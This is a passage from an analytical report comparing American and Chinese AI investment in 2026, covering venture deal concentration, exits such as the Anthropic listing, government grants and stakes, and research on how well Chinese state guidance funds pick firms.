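NVCA estimates that up to 30 percent of the value of American AI deals involves some version of this loop, in which a startup spends its investor's money on computing from that investor. NVCA adds that this doesn't make the investments fictitious, which seems right because the startup gets computing it needs and the investor owns shares that may become very valuable. But because some of the money returns to the investor, these deals provide less new funding than their headline value suggests. If the startup fails, the investor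 loses both a customer and its shareholding.

The corporate share of American AI funding is easy to overstate, because figures for it can count the full value of every round that a corporation joined. 克侠, citing a PitchBook analyst note of July 21, 2026, reports that corporate investors account for a record 87.9 percent of the value of American AI venture deals. The article gets some other numbers wrong, saying for example that SpaceX raised $8.6 billion in its listing, when it raised $75 billion. But the 87.9 percent figure is consistent with the PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor*, which put AI deals in the first half of 2026 at $355.9 billion and all deals with a corporate investor at $330.1 billion. If 87.9 percent of the AI money was in rounds that a corporation joined, AI made up about 95 percent of the corporate total, and 克侠 separately gives that share as above 90 percent.

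But the number doesn't support 克侠's claim that corporations are the biggest funders, because PitchBook counts the whole round whenever a corporation takes part. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts. In 2025, corporations, hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and other non-traditional investors joined deals that made up 83 percent of all American venture investment, but NVCA estimates that they supplied only a quarter to a third of the money. Corporations also joined only 21.1 percent of deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, and most startups receive no money from them.

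### The exits of 2026

American funds can exit through a listing, a takeover or a secondary sale, in which they sell their shares privately to another investor. Investors sold about $106 billion of startup shares through secondary sales in 2025, though shares in 20 companies accounted for 86 percent of the trading.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, produced most of the exit value in 2026. It bought xAI for $250 billion early in the year, listed in June at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, and agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in its own shares. PitchBook-NVCA count a company's entire valuation as exit value, which is much more than the cash that changes hands. SpaceX sold only $75 billion of shares in its listing. Cerebras, which designs AI chips, also listed, at $34.3 billion, but its shares have since lost about 45 percent of their value, according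 to *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026).

Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion. The banks that handled the sale then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day. According to Cailian Press (财联社), they closed the next day at $88.91, about 7 percent above the offer price of $83.

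Anthropic's venture investors have made large gains on paper. Just before the company's listing, 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) put Menlo Ventures' stake at about 21 times its cost and the main venture firms' combined holdings at more than $100 billion. Sound Ventures invested about $435 million, and its stake grew to roughly $7 billion, about 16 times its cost (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025, and its stake is worth more than $26 billion, about four times as much.

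Even with the 21-fold return on its winner, the thirty-bet fund in the earlier example would get back only 1.3 times its money. Anthropic matters so much to Menlo because Menlo invested so much in it. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) values Menlo's holding at about $25 billion, which implies that it cost around $1 billion. Firms that put a lot of money into one leading AI company have done better than they would have with equal bets, and others now have a reason to copy them.

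Amazon and Google have gained far more from Anthropic than all its main venture investors combined. Their holdings were worth about $330 billion together at the end of the first week. More than 400 venture firms own shares in Anthropic, but none owns more than 5 percent, according to PitchBook data cited by Cailian Press (财联社).

After a company lists, limited partners are paid only when the fund sells its shares or hands them over, and existing shareholders normally agree to wait some months before selling. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* describes firms that are in no hurry to sell. NVCA calculated that limited partners paid $322 billion more into funds than they received from 2022 to 2024. If the venture firms paid out all $100 billion, it would cover less than a third of that gap, and only investors in those particular funds would receive it.

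Other companies have found it no easier to exit. Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst, told Garfinkle a week before the listing that "the IPO window has not reopened", and that without the giant listings, exits in 2026 were as low as in every year since the pandemic. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 private companies were worth at least $1 billion each. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. If Anthropic does well, more companies might list, and Zheng expects strong trading to encourage new deals.

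### Grants, contracts and tax breaks

The federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, 14 times as much as the government spent in those twelve years. The federal total includes money that didn't go to startups, and it leaves out tax breaks and general research funding that helped produce modern AI. It is still small. By comparison, China's central government has put about $14 billion into a single venture fund.

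The most direct help for a young company comes from two research programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and the smaller Small Business Technology Transfer. Under Small Business Innovation Research, federal agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 percent of it for small businesses. A company first gets a small award to test whether an idea works, then a larger one, commonly of $1 million to $2 million, to develop it. The government takes no shares in the company. The programmes lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since renewed them until 2031, with new rules on security and on bringing products to market. The larger award can pay for several engineers for a year, but not for training a large model.

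The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, often supports work before there is a company to invest in. In 2004 it offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross a desert course, and no car finished. The next year a Stanford team won $2 million. Its leader, Sebastian Thrun, went on to start Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, listed by PitchBook-NVCA at $126 billion. Waymo's success also depended on many other things, but private investors were funding little work of this kind in 2004.

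In-Q-Tel is the closest American counterpart to a Chinese guidance fund. The CIA set it up in 1999 as an independent non-profit that invests in startups whose products intelligence agencies could use. It typically buys a small stake alongside private investors and pays the company to adapt its product. Its early investments include the data-analysis company Palantir and Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth. Unlike a city's guidance fund, it looks for tools for a particular customer and doesn't need the company to relocate.

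The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such sums are minor for the biggest developers, but a first military contract can persuade private investors that a small defence startup has a market.

Tax breaks reach far more companies, and officials don't choose who gets them. From 2022 companies had to deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, over five years. A startup that spent all of its $5 million revenue on engineers could deduct only $500,000 in the first year, so it owed $945,000 in tax despite making no profit. A 2025 law let companies deduct the full cost immediately again. It also widened a tax exemption for people who sell shares in small companies, and kept the rule that taxes most of a fund manager's share of profits as a capital gain, according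 to NVCA, which lobbied for all three. That last rule saves the manager who earned $61 million in the earlier example roughly $10 million compared with the top rate on wages.

### From grants to shares

The federal government had promised the chip maker Intel grants under a 2022 law to support chip production. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of promised money into shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9 percent of the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Wuhan had moved its industrial money from subsidies to equity ten years earlier for much the same reason, so that the public would own something in return.

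The approach soon spread from Intel, an old and very large company, to startups. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which is developing lasers for chip making, in exchange for shares.

By mid-2026 the administration was reportedly talking to OpenAI and other leading AI developers about buying stakes before they listed, according to Zhang in The Wire China. The reports described discussions but no agreed size or price. Zhang also sees an unusual coalition forming around a public wealth fund, which would hold shares in AI companies for the benefit of citizens. President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both supported versions of the idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ones. Anthropic has since listed, so the government could now buy its shares on the market. OpenAI has delayed its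 listing to 2027, which leaves time for the government to buy a stake before then.

The main argument for government stakes in AI companies is that AI may create huge wealth for a small number of shareholders, and that ordinary people should own part of it. Taxpayers also paid for some of the research and may carry some of the risks. The public's gain would depend on the price it pays. A government that buys shares at the market price profits only if they rise further. If companies hand over shares for nothing, the stake works like a tax. At Intel, the government received shares for money it had already promised. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American.

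Zhang's first objection is that a government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it may hesitate to act against the company on safety, competition or content. With the stake just described, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion on paper. Corporate tax already gives the government an interest in company profits, but a falling share price is much more visible. Non-voting shares would limit political control over the company but wouldn't remove the conflict. A fund that held a little of every large company would weaken the conflict, since a loss at one AI developer could be a gain for its rivals.

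The other objection is that investors and managers would take greater risks if the government were a shareholder, because they would expect a rescue. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, drew criticism for suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance its computing infrastructure. A stake would make it harder for officials to let a company fail, because they would have to explain the loss of public money as well as jobs. It wouldn't oblige them to rescue the company, though, and governments have rescued companies in which they owned no shares.

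American critics of public stakes also point to waste and corruption in China's chip funds. Zhang thinks this comparison is out of date because China now uses state investment to coordinate a network of companies. Zhang's example is the national AI fund's planned investment in DeepSeek, which Zhang thinks would encourage the company to design its models for Chinese chips. However, DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips while the fund was still negotiating, so the example doesn't show that the government needed to own shares to get that result.

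## Whose AI capital is more concentrated?

American venture money in 2026 has gone mostly to a few companies in one region working on one technology. Most Chinese money ultimately belongs to one owner, the state, but many governments handle it and thousands of firms receive it. The contrast is hard to measure because the best-known totals for the two countries cover different kinds of money.

### How much more does the United States invest?

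Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. In generative AI, the totals were $163.6 billion and $1.5 billion. Stanford HAI also counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 161 in China.

The figures come from Quid, a data company. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Quid draws on two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, searches companies' descriptions and websites for AI keywords, and covers companies that raised more than $1.5 million. A Chinese startup may not appear if its city fund never announced the investment. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison leaves out government-backed money and so probably understates China's total.

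Other sources show a smaller gap, even without counting state money. The OECD estimates that American AI firms raised $194 billion in venture capital in 2025 and Chinese ones $13.9 billion, a ratio of 14 to 1. NVCA has a similar American total of $209 billion. Quid's total is probably larger because it also counts private equity deals.

Alongside its comparison, Stanford HAI gives two figures for Chinese state money, $912 billion and $184 billion. Both come from Beraja and colleagues, and neither can simply be added to the $12.4 billion.

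The $912 billion covers government funds in every industry, and only about a fifth went to AI. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as money the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023 and in another as the funds' total capital, which could include unspent money. Adding the full amount to China's $131.8 billion in private AI investment since 2013 would give more than $1 trillion, making it appear that China had outspent the United States, where the private total was $757.3 billion.

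The $184 billion is the AI part, which went to 9,623 firms between 2000 and 2023. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in China's company register for keywords. Their list includes "automation", "robotics" and "big data" as well as "deep learning", so a company that automates warehouses could count. The search matched 1.4 million registered companies. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, wrongly counts them all as recipients. It says 23 percent of the $912 billion went to 1.4 million AI-related firms, which would be about $150,000 each. The 9,623 firms that received money got about $19 million each on average.

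Even with the right number of firms, $184 billion is a total for many years and $12.4 billion is a total for one. To combine them, one has to guess how much the state invested in AI in 2025. If the $184 billion is spread evenly over ten years, the state adds $18.4 billion a year, China's total rises to $30.8 billion, and the ratio falls from 23 to about 9. Other assumptions are just as defensible:

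| Assumed state investment in Chinese AI in 2025 | Added to $12.4 billion | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 23 to 1 |
| $184 billion spread over 10 years | $18.4 billion | 9 to 1 |
| $184 billion spread over all 23 years | $8 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Ten-year average, but Quid already counts about half of it | $8.8 billion | 13 to 1 |
| Twice the ten-year average | $36.8 billion | 6 to 1 |

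Some state money may be counted twice. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 also had private investors, and those firms received 52 percent of the government funds' AI money. If Quid records the whole round when a state fund and a private fund invest together, the $12.4 billion already includes the state fund's share. However, government funds' AI investment grew steadily after 2015, so spreading it evenly across years probably understates recent years. All five rows also assume that Quid and Beraja and colleagues define an AI company the same way, which they don't.

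The $184 billion is a total for many years, so it is better compared with other multi-year totals. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put $471 billion into American AI and $119 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Adding the whole $184 billion to China's side lowers the ratio to 1.6 to 1. The ratio would be higher if some money is counted in both Chinese figures, and lower if state investments made after mid-2023, which the $184 billion leaves out, were included. Most of the American lead is recent, with 38 percent of the private money that American AI companies raised from 2013 to 2025 arriving in 2025.

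Yue reports that investment in China's whole private equity and venture market, from state and private investors together, came to 565.4 billion yuan, or about $84 billion, in the first half of 2026. Nearly 68 percent of it, about $57 billion, went into information technology, chips and biotechnology. American AI companies raised $355.9 billion, about six times as much as those three Chinese sectors combined. Some Chinese AI companies, such as robot makers, may fall outside these sectors, but much of the $57 billion went to drugs and to chips unrelated to AI. The American lead in AI funding in 2026 is therefore probably well above 6 to 1, even with Chinese state money included.

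### Who receives the money

American startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to NVCA. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5 percent of the total. In the first quarter, NVCA reports, five rounds raised $195.6 billion, or 73 percent of that quarter's total. OpenAI raised $122 billion of this, and the other four rounds went to Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and the data company Databricks. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, so these five companies received about 63 percent of all American venture money in the half-year.

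Capital was already concentrated before 2026. According to NVCA, half of the money invested in 2025 went to 0.05 percent of deals, which works out to about eight. The average American AI deal grew from $14 million in 2023 to $109 million in the first half of 2026.

The amount raised in smaller rounds has held roughly steady, however. Rounds under $100 million raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Their share of the total fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026 because megadeals grew so much.

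The number of companies getting started is also rising. NVCA estimates that 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on pace for a record of more than 10,000. One reason is that AI coding tools have made software cheaper to build, so founders need less money to start. If each of those companies had raised $3 million, the median seed round, together they would have received $17 billion, about 4 percent of the half-year's total. American venture dollars are more concentrated than ever, even though they are reaching more companies than ever.

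No source gives a comparable share for China's five largest recipients. State funds backed 9,623 AI firms, and their average payment was less than $9.2 million, which suggests that the money was widely spread. But an average can hide a few very large investments, and the data end in 2023, before the current wave of Chinese model developers raised most of their money.

More recent evidence points to a split market. Yue describes a "dumbbell", with money crowding into very young companies at one end and rounds of a billion yuan or more for AI leaders at the other. Government policy pushes money towards the very young companies. Chen reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small". Companies in between, which have a product and need money to expand, struggle to raise it unless they are in a fashionable industry. Similarly, in the United States,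 Chambless writes in NVCA's report that money remains scarce for startups without a strong AI story or a leading position in their market. But Chinese megadeals are much smaller. A billion yuan is about $150 million, which is the median round for a late-stage American startup.

### Who supplies the money and who manages it

Chen, citing the data provider Zerone, reports that the Chinese state supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Yue reports Zero2IPO data showing that state-backed managers ran 71 percent of the market's capital in mid-2026. The first figure measures who supplied the capital and the second who managed it, so they don't necessarily conflict.

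Both can be right, because Zerone counts limited partners and Zero2IPO counts managers, and a private manager can manage state money. Suppose the state supplied 90 of every 100 yuan in the market and state-backed managers ran 71 of them. Private managers would run the other 29 yuan, but only 10 yuan would be private money, so at least 19 of the 29, or about two thirds, would come from the state.

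The figures also cover different periods. Zerone's covers money promised in a single year, while Zero2IPO's covers all the money managers hold, including funds raised years ago, when private investors supplied a larger share. If the state keeps supplying 90 percent of new money, its share of the total will keep rising as old funds close.

A single fund can also distort a year's figures. In the first quarter of 2025, investors committed 567.4 billion yuan to Chinese private equity, and state-linked investors supplied 93 percent of the institutional money, according to TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift* (2025). The third phase of the national chip fund committed 224 billion yuan, about 40 percent of the total, and accounted for much of the quarter's growth. Without it, the state-linked share would still have been about 88 percent.

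The 71 percent figure is more useful to an AI founder for judging who will decide on an investment, and the 90 percent figure for judging whose conditions will come with the money.

In the United States, private limited partners supply most of the money, but a few venture firms raise much of it. According to NVCA, five firms raised 73.1 percent of the new money that limited partners committed in the first quarter of 2026, the next ten raised 15.4 percent, and all the others raised 11.5 percent. That quarter overstates the concentration, because large firms raise money only every few years and Andreessen Horowitz happened to raise $15 billion then. But concentration has also grown over the longer term. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that funds of at least $500 million held 58.7 percent of the money that American venture firms had raised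 but not yet invested, up from 39.9 percent a decade earlier.

Capital is therefore concentrated at a different point in each country. Chinese fund managers answer mostly to one kind of investor, while American limited partners give most of their money to a few managers. An American founder rejected by the largest firms can try hundreds of smaller ones, but those firms have little money for a company that needs $100 million. A Chinese founder rejected by one city can try another, because cities compete for companies, but all the cities work from the same national list of priorities.

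### Where the money goes

Companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received $98.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 69 percent of American venture money, from 21 percent of the deals, according to NVCA's regional breakdown. The Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston together received 87 percent. The money is concentrated there largely because it went to a few companies, and most of the biggest AI companies are in San Francisco. Without Anthropic's $65 billion round, the Bay Area's share would have been 43 percent.

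NVCA expects the geographic concentration to last if money keeps following the few people who can build the most advanced models, most of whom live on the West Coast. The concentration may be easing among emerging managers, meaning firms with a short record. For the first time in 20 years, New York overtook the Bay Area in funds raised by these managers, according to *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026). They control little money, so the change will not soon affect where most of the dollars go.

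China's government funds are spread across most provinces, but the largest sums can still go to Beijing. The city took 52.4 percent of the money committed in the first quarter of 2025, according to TMTPost, which attributes this to the more than 30 large state-backed funds there. Much of that share probably reflects the chip fund, which backed managers based in Beijing. If all its 224 billion yuan went to them, Beijing's share of the remaining money was about 21 percent.

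The American figures are based on where companies are located, while the Chinese figures appear to be based on where funds are located. The Chinese figures therefore don't show how evenly AI startups are spread, since a fund manager in Beijing can invest in a factory in Hefei.

### How many technologies the money backs

AI companies received 86 percent of American venture money in the first half of 2026 but only 43 percent of the deals. Without the five largest recipients, AI's share of the money would still have been more than 60 percent. PitchBook defines AI broadly enough to include the payments company Stripe and the prediction market Polymarket. But AI's share was 42 percent in 2023 by the same definition, so the breadth of the definition can't explain the rise.

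AI's share of American startup funding has since slipped. American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 82.7 percent of it went to AI, according to Dominguez (2026), *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*. NVCA's page gives the same percentage. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which roughly 69 percent went to AI. Both third-quarter figures are approximate because PitchBook revises earlier quarters as it learns of more deals.

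Chinese government funds spread their money over more industries than American venture investors did, at least until 2023. AI made up 23 percent of the government funds' investment and 21 percent of private Chinese funds' investment, compared with about 30 percent of American venture capital from 2016 to 2023. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese government and private funds also favored similar industries. Four of the five industries that received the most money were the same for both groups, starting with computers, chips and electronics.

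Chinese investors have since converged on AI as well. Yue reports that Wu Xiaopeng, a manager at the state-owned Guoxin Fund, says most of its projects are now related to AI and warns that "emotion is running ahead of evidence". Yue adds that guidance funds, which officials set up to take risks that private investors avoided, now bid up prices in the same deals as everyone else. NVCA writes that American venture capital "has entered the era of consensus deals". Chinese investors share goals partly because officials publish them, while American investors all need very large exits and expect AI companies to provide them.

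| Meaning of "concentrated" | United States | China | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few investors | Five firms raised 73% of new venture money in early 2026, from many limited partners | The state supplied over 90% of new capital in 2025, through more than 2,000 government funds | China by owner; the United States probably by manager |
| Few recipients | Five companies took about 63% of the money in the first half of 2026 | State funds backed 9,623 AI firms by 2023; no figure for the top five | Probably the United States |
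| Few places | The Bay Area took 69% of the money in spring 2026 | Beijing took 52% of new capital in early 2025, but government funds operate in most provinces | Probably the United States |
| Few goals | AI took 86% of the money in the first half of 2026 | Three sectors, including AI, took nearly 68% in the same period | The United States |

The American figures could soon become less extreme, because xAI and Anthropic have left the venture market and OpenAI plans to follow. NVCA expects fewer rounds of this size in the near term, though it thinks other companies may start raising tens of billions. In China, the number of state investors may fall as counties invest in funds run by cities and provinces instead of setting up their own.

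## Do Chinese state funds pick AI firms well, and does private money follow?

Chinese state money reaches thousands of AI firms. Officials may be finding good companies that private investors miss, or they may be handing out money without choosing carefully. To find out, researchers have studied how firms performed before and after the state invested, and whether private investors followed. Economists call the effect crowding in when public investment attracts private investment, and crowding out when it displaces it.

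### From a city's fund to a company

Beraja and colleagues have done the most detailed work on AI. They took their list of government funds from two commercial databases and traced the funds' holdings in company registration records. They count a robot maker as state-backed if, for example, a city's fund holds shares in an intermediate fund that holds shares in the robot maker. Such chains ran through 6,514 intermediate funds to 45,419 companies, including the 9,623 AI firms. For comparison, they collected 331,302 records of private investments in Chinese companies.

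This method can count a company as state-backed even if no official chose it, so the results mix officials' choices with those of professional managers. Only about a fifth of the state's AI transactions were direct investments by a government fund. In the others, the manager of another fund picked the company, and some of those managers work for private firms.

The researchers judged each firm by how many software products it had made before its first outside investment, typically in its third year, and by the end of 2023.

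### More state money in poorer provinces

Beraja and colleagues compared each province's share of China's AI firms with its share of the money in government and private funds. Government money was spread across provinces roughly as AI firms were, and the provinces that had more than their share were usually poor. Rich provinces had more than their share of private money, and some poorer provinces had almost none. Not every founder can move to Beijing or Shenzhen to look for investors, because China restricts movement between regions. In poorer provinces, government funds from a firm's own area also supplied a larger part of the state's AI money.

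Cheng and colleagues also mapped state venture deals and found them disproportionately on the richer coast. The two maps are compatible because Cheng and colleagues counted deals in every industry and did not adjust for where companies are. State funds can do most of their deals on the coast and still be less concentrated there than private funds.

Local funds also seem to be better at choosing firms. Firms with a state investor from their own area had about the same software record beforehand as firms with a state investor from elsewhere. By 2023, after adjusting for earlier output, the locally backed firms had made about 1.7 more products, or 9 percent of the average for state-backed firms. The equivalent gain for private funds was 4.8 products, or 20 percent. Local investors may know things about founders that outsiders can't easily learn. But a city can also help a company after investing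 in it, for example by becoming a customer, and the software counts don't separate good judgment from later help.

### Weaker records and faster growth

State-backed firms had weaker records than privately backed ones when they first raised money. Beraja and colleagues report that the privately backed firms had produced three times as much software by then. State-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500 percent to the end of 2023, against about 380 percent for privately backed ones.

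Both results depend on how the firms are compared. The factor of three comes from a statistical model that compares firms started in the same year and province, and estimates how much more software each kind of investor's firms had made than firms without an investor. The gap is much smaller in the plain averages that Beraja and colleagues also give.

| Software products per firm | State-backed | Privately backed |
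|---|---|---|
| Model: extra products before investment, compared with unfunded firms | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Model: extra products by the end of 2023 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Plain average before investment | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Plain average by the end of 2023 | 19.5 | 24.1 |
| Growth implied by the plain averages | 251% | 237% |

In the plain averages, privately backed firms started with only 1.3 times as much software as state-backed firms, and state-backed firms' lead in growth almost disappears. These averages understate the difference between the two groups because firms with both kinds of investor are counted in both. By either method, though, state-backed firms started and finished with less software. Privately backed firms also added more products.

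The faster percentage growth is partly due to a smaller starting number. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while a firm that goes from ten to forty grows by 300 percent but adds six times as many products.

Software counts are also a rough measure of quality. A small scheduling tool and a leading language model each count as one product, and a robot maker that develops a better motor may produce little software. The counts don't measure sales, users or profits.

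Beraja and colleagues argue that the results are hard to reconcile with theories that stress corruption or waste, because state-backed firms did much better than firms without investors. But firms without investors are easy to outperform. They are the unfunded companies among the 1.4 million that matched the researchers' AI keywords, and the average company in the whole sample had made less than one product by 2023. A company that receives several million dollars can hire programmers and produce more software even if the fund chose badly.

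The commercial databases rely largely on what funds disclose, and Beraja and colleagues warn that this may favour high-profile, late-stage and successful deals. They filled gaps with the registration records, which should also include failures. If some bias remains, and cities are slower than private funds to publicise failed deals, state-backed firms would look better than they were.

The weaker records of state-funded firms may also partly reflect which firms were willing to take the money, rather than what officials were looking for. Stronger firms may have other offers and turn the state down. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that the best-performing private fund managers are the keenest to avoid state capital.

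### Does a state investment act as a signal?

Of the AI firms founded after 2010 that had both state and private investors, 71 percent received state money first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the state's choice as information. A Chinese company's prospects depend heavily on government policy, which is hard for outsiders to predict. When a government fund buys shares in a company, private investors learn that officials have looked at it and probably expect it to fit future policy, which makes them more willing to invest.

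If this is right, the state's direct investment in a company should attract more private money than an investment through another fund, which reveals little about officials' views of the company. The evidence fits this prediction. Among 6,679 AI firms that had a state investor before any private one, 53 percent later received private money. Compared with firms that had received state money only indirectly and from outside their area, firms were 21 percentage points more likely to receive private money if a government fund from their own area had invested directly, and 17 points more likely if a government fund from elsewhere had invested directly. They were only 7 points more likely if a local government fund had invested indirectly.

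Government investment should also matter more as a signal when investors have little other information about a firm. A direct investment by a local government fund was associated with a 23-percentage-point higher chance of private follow-up for firms with below-average software output, compared with 14 points for firms with above-average output. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. The gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about two. The above-average group also has only 1,266 firms.

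The size of the investment could also explain some of the difference between direct and indirect investments. An intermediate fund divides a government's contribution among several companies, so each may get much less state money than a company that a government fund backs directly. A company with more money is more likely to survive until a private investor backs it. The comparison adjusts for a company's start year and province, but not for the size of the investment.

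Private investors may also care more about a company's political connections than about its technology. Beraja and colleagues doubt that local favouritism is the main explanation, because private investors responded about as strongly to investment by governments from outside the firm's area. They accept that connections and more complex forms of corruption may play a role, and say they can't determine how the state identifies promising firms.

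The 71 percent figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between direct and indirect investments, because a state investment that comes first may not cause the private investment that follows. Suppose a city fund and a private fund both meet a robot maker in March. The city invests in June and the private fund invests the following January, after a slower review. The private fund might have invested even if the city had not. Private investment can also influence state investment. Startup Genome, which publishes research on startups, reports that increases in private venture activity tended to precede increases in government funding, and that government programmes moved into the industries private investors had chosen.

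Banks may respond to state investments too. Using data from a large Chinese commercial bank, *Government Venture Capital* (2026) found that firms with state venture money borrowed and invested more, while firms with private venture money did not. Suppliers or customers of the state-backed firms also benefited. The bank might take state investment as a sign that a firm is a good borrower, or officials might be encouraging it to lend to the same companies.

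### Cities that lost their subsidies

To test whether state investment causes private investment, researchers need cities where the state invested more for reasons unrelated to local companies' prospects. Cheng and colleagues used the 2014 Budget Law reform, which most affected cities that relied on subsidies. They measured each city's subsidies relative to the size of its economy from 2011 to 2013, then compared how high-subsidy and low-subsidy cities changed from 2009 to 2021. Before the reform, state venture investing had followed similar trends in both groups.

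Take two otherwise similar cities, one of which had paid subsidies at twice the rate of the other. The estimates imply these differences after the reform, beyond any that existed before:

| Outcome | City with twice the subsidy rate |
|---|---|
| State venture deals | 30% more |
| Private venture deals | 28% more |
| New firms | 5% fewer |
| Registered capital of the average new firm | 4% higher |
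| Patent applications | No clear difference |
| Patents granted | 18% more |
| Citations to patents | 56% more |

Private deals rose almost as much as state deals, which is good evidence that state money did not simply crowd out private money. The increase was largest in deals that state and private funds did together, but deals involving only private funds also increased. Cheng and colleagues describe the government as vouching for a company by investing in it, much as Beraja and colleagues do.

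However, whether private money followed state investment seems to have depended on the city. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at cities where private funds had already done a large share of the deals and cities whose state funds had often invested alongside private ones. Cities with neither advantage saw no clear rise in private investment. These estimates are imprecise, but they give some reason to doubt that state investment is most useful where private investors are missing. A government fund in a poor province can invest where private funds don't, but private investors may not follow.

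Cheng and colleagues found increases in both patents granted and patent citations, but only the increase in citations remained statistically significant when they allowed each province to have its own trend. The increase in patents granted may therefore reflect provinces that were already improving. Citations are a better sign of quality because they show that later inventors used the work. The rise in registered capital, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a sign of better new firms, is small and uncertain.

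The main difficulty is that the reform changed two things at once, because cities paid fewer subsidies and also bought more shares. If subsidies had been keeping weak firms alive or paying for useless patents, cutting them could raise average quality even if the new funds invested badly. The results therefore support the claim that buying shares works better than paying subsidies, but they are weaker evidence that state venture funds work well in themselves.

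An earlier programme provides some evidence that state investment attracts private money. *Can Governments Foster the Development of Venture Capital?* (Fei, 2018) studied a central government scheme from 1999 to 2013 and found that it raised local investment by both state and private funds and doubled the number of successful companies. Fei attributes the private increase to investors who had worked together before and to shared ownership of venture firms. Private investors may follow state money because of these relationships, even if they don't take the state's choice of a company as a sign of its quality.

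### Do state funds prefer young or mature companies?

Beraja and colleagues describe government funds that back promising firms with weak records and reduce uncertainty early in a firm's life. Cheng and colleagues found that the companies state funds invest in are older and have more registered capital than those private funds invest in. They suggest that officials fear losing public money and want visible jobs and factories soon.

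The two studies' findings conflict less than their interpretations. A ten-year-old maker of factory equipment with plenty of capital and one software product would count as mature by one measure and weak by the other, and such firms could well be common among state investments. Cheng and colleagues found that state funds favour manufacturing more than private funds do, and Beraja and colleagues include "automation" and "robotics" in their AI keywords. The studies also define state funds differently. Cheng and colleagues require the state to hold more than 25 percent of a fund, while Beraja and colleagues trace the shareholdings of government funds down through other funds. Cheng and colleagues also cover every industry, so AI could be an exception to their findings.

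But the preference for older firms weakens the claim that state funds discover hidden talent. Having few products is a worse sign in a firm's tenth year than in its second, when it may mean little. State funds could also be the first to invest in an old company because private investors had turned it down for years. Neither team compares the ages of state-backed and privately backed AI firms, which would help test the claim.

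### Companies that never start

A government fund can choose good companies and still leave a city with fewer startups. Isabelle Zhang (2025), in *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, compared 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, before and after each set up a government venture fund. Early-stage venture investment rose, but the number of new firms fell. More firms started in industries the government favoured, and fewer in others.

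In 22 interviews, investors, advisers and lawyers told Isabelle Zhang that private funds move towards the state's priorities to get later funding, quicker approvals and an easier path to a stock-market listing. Many government programmes also protect fund managers from liability for losses in favoured industries, while managers who back unapproved industries face more legal risk. These incentives draw private money towards chip designers and away from, say, companies that make software for restaurants. AI startups probably gain, since AI is a priority almost everywhere.

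Cheng and colleagues also found fewer new firms, which makes that result more credible, though they interpret the decline as the market screening out weak entrants. The two studies reached different results on innovation. Isabelle Zhang found that cities with government funds produced fewer invention patents, which examiners review closely, and more design patents, which they don't. The results may differ because Isabelle Zhang studied cities that added a fund, whereas the Budget Law study covered cities that also gave up subsidies, and those subsidies had problems of their own.

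The rise in design patents also gives a reason for caution about the growth of state-backed AI firms. If local officials like results they can count, a company partly owned by a city has a reason to split its work into more software products, and some of the 500 percent growth could come from this.

### When private investors retreat

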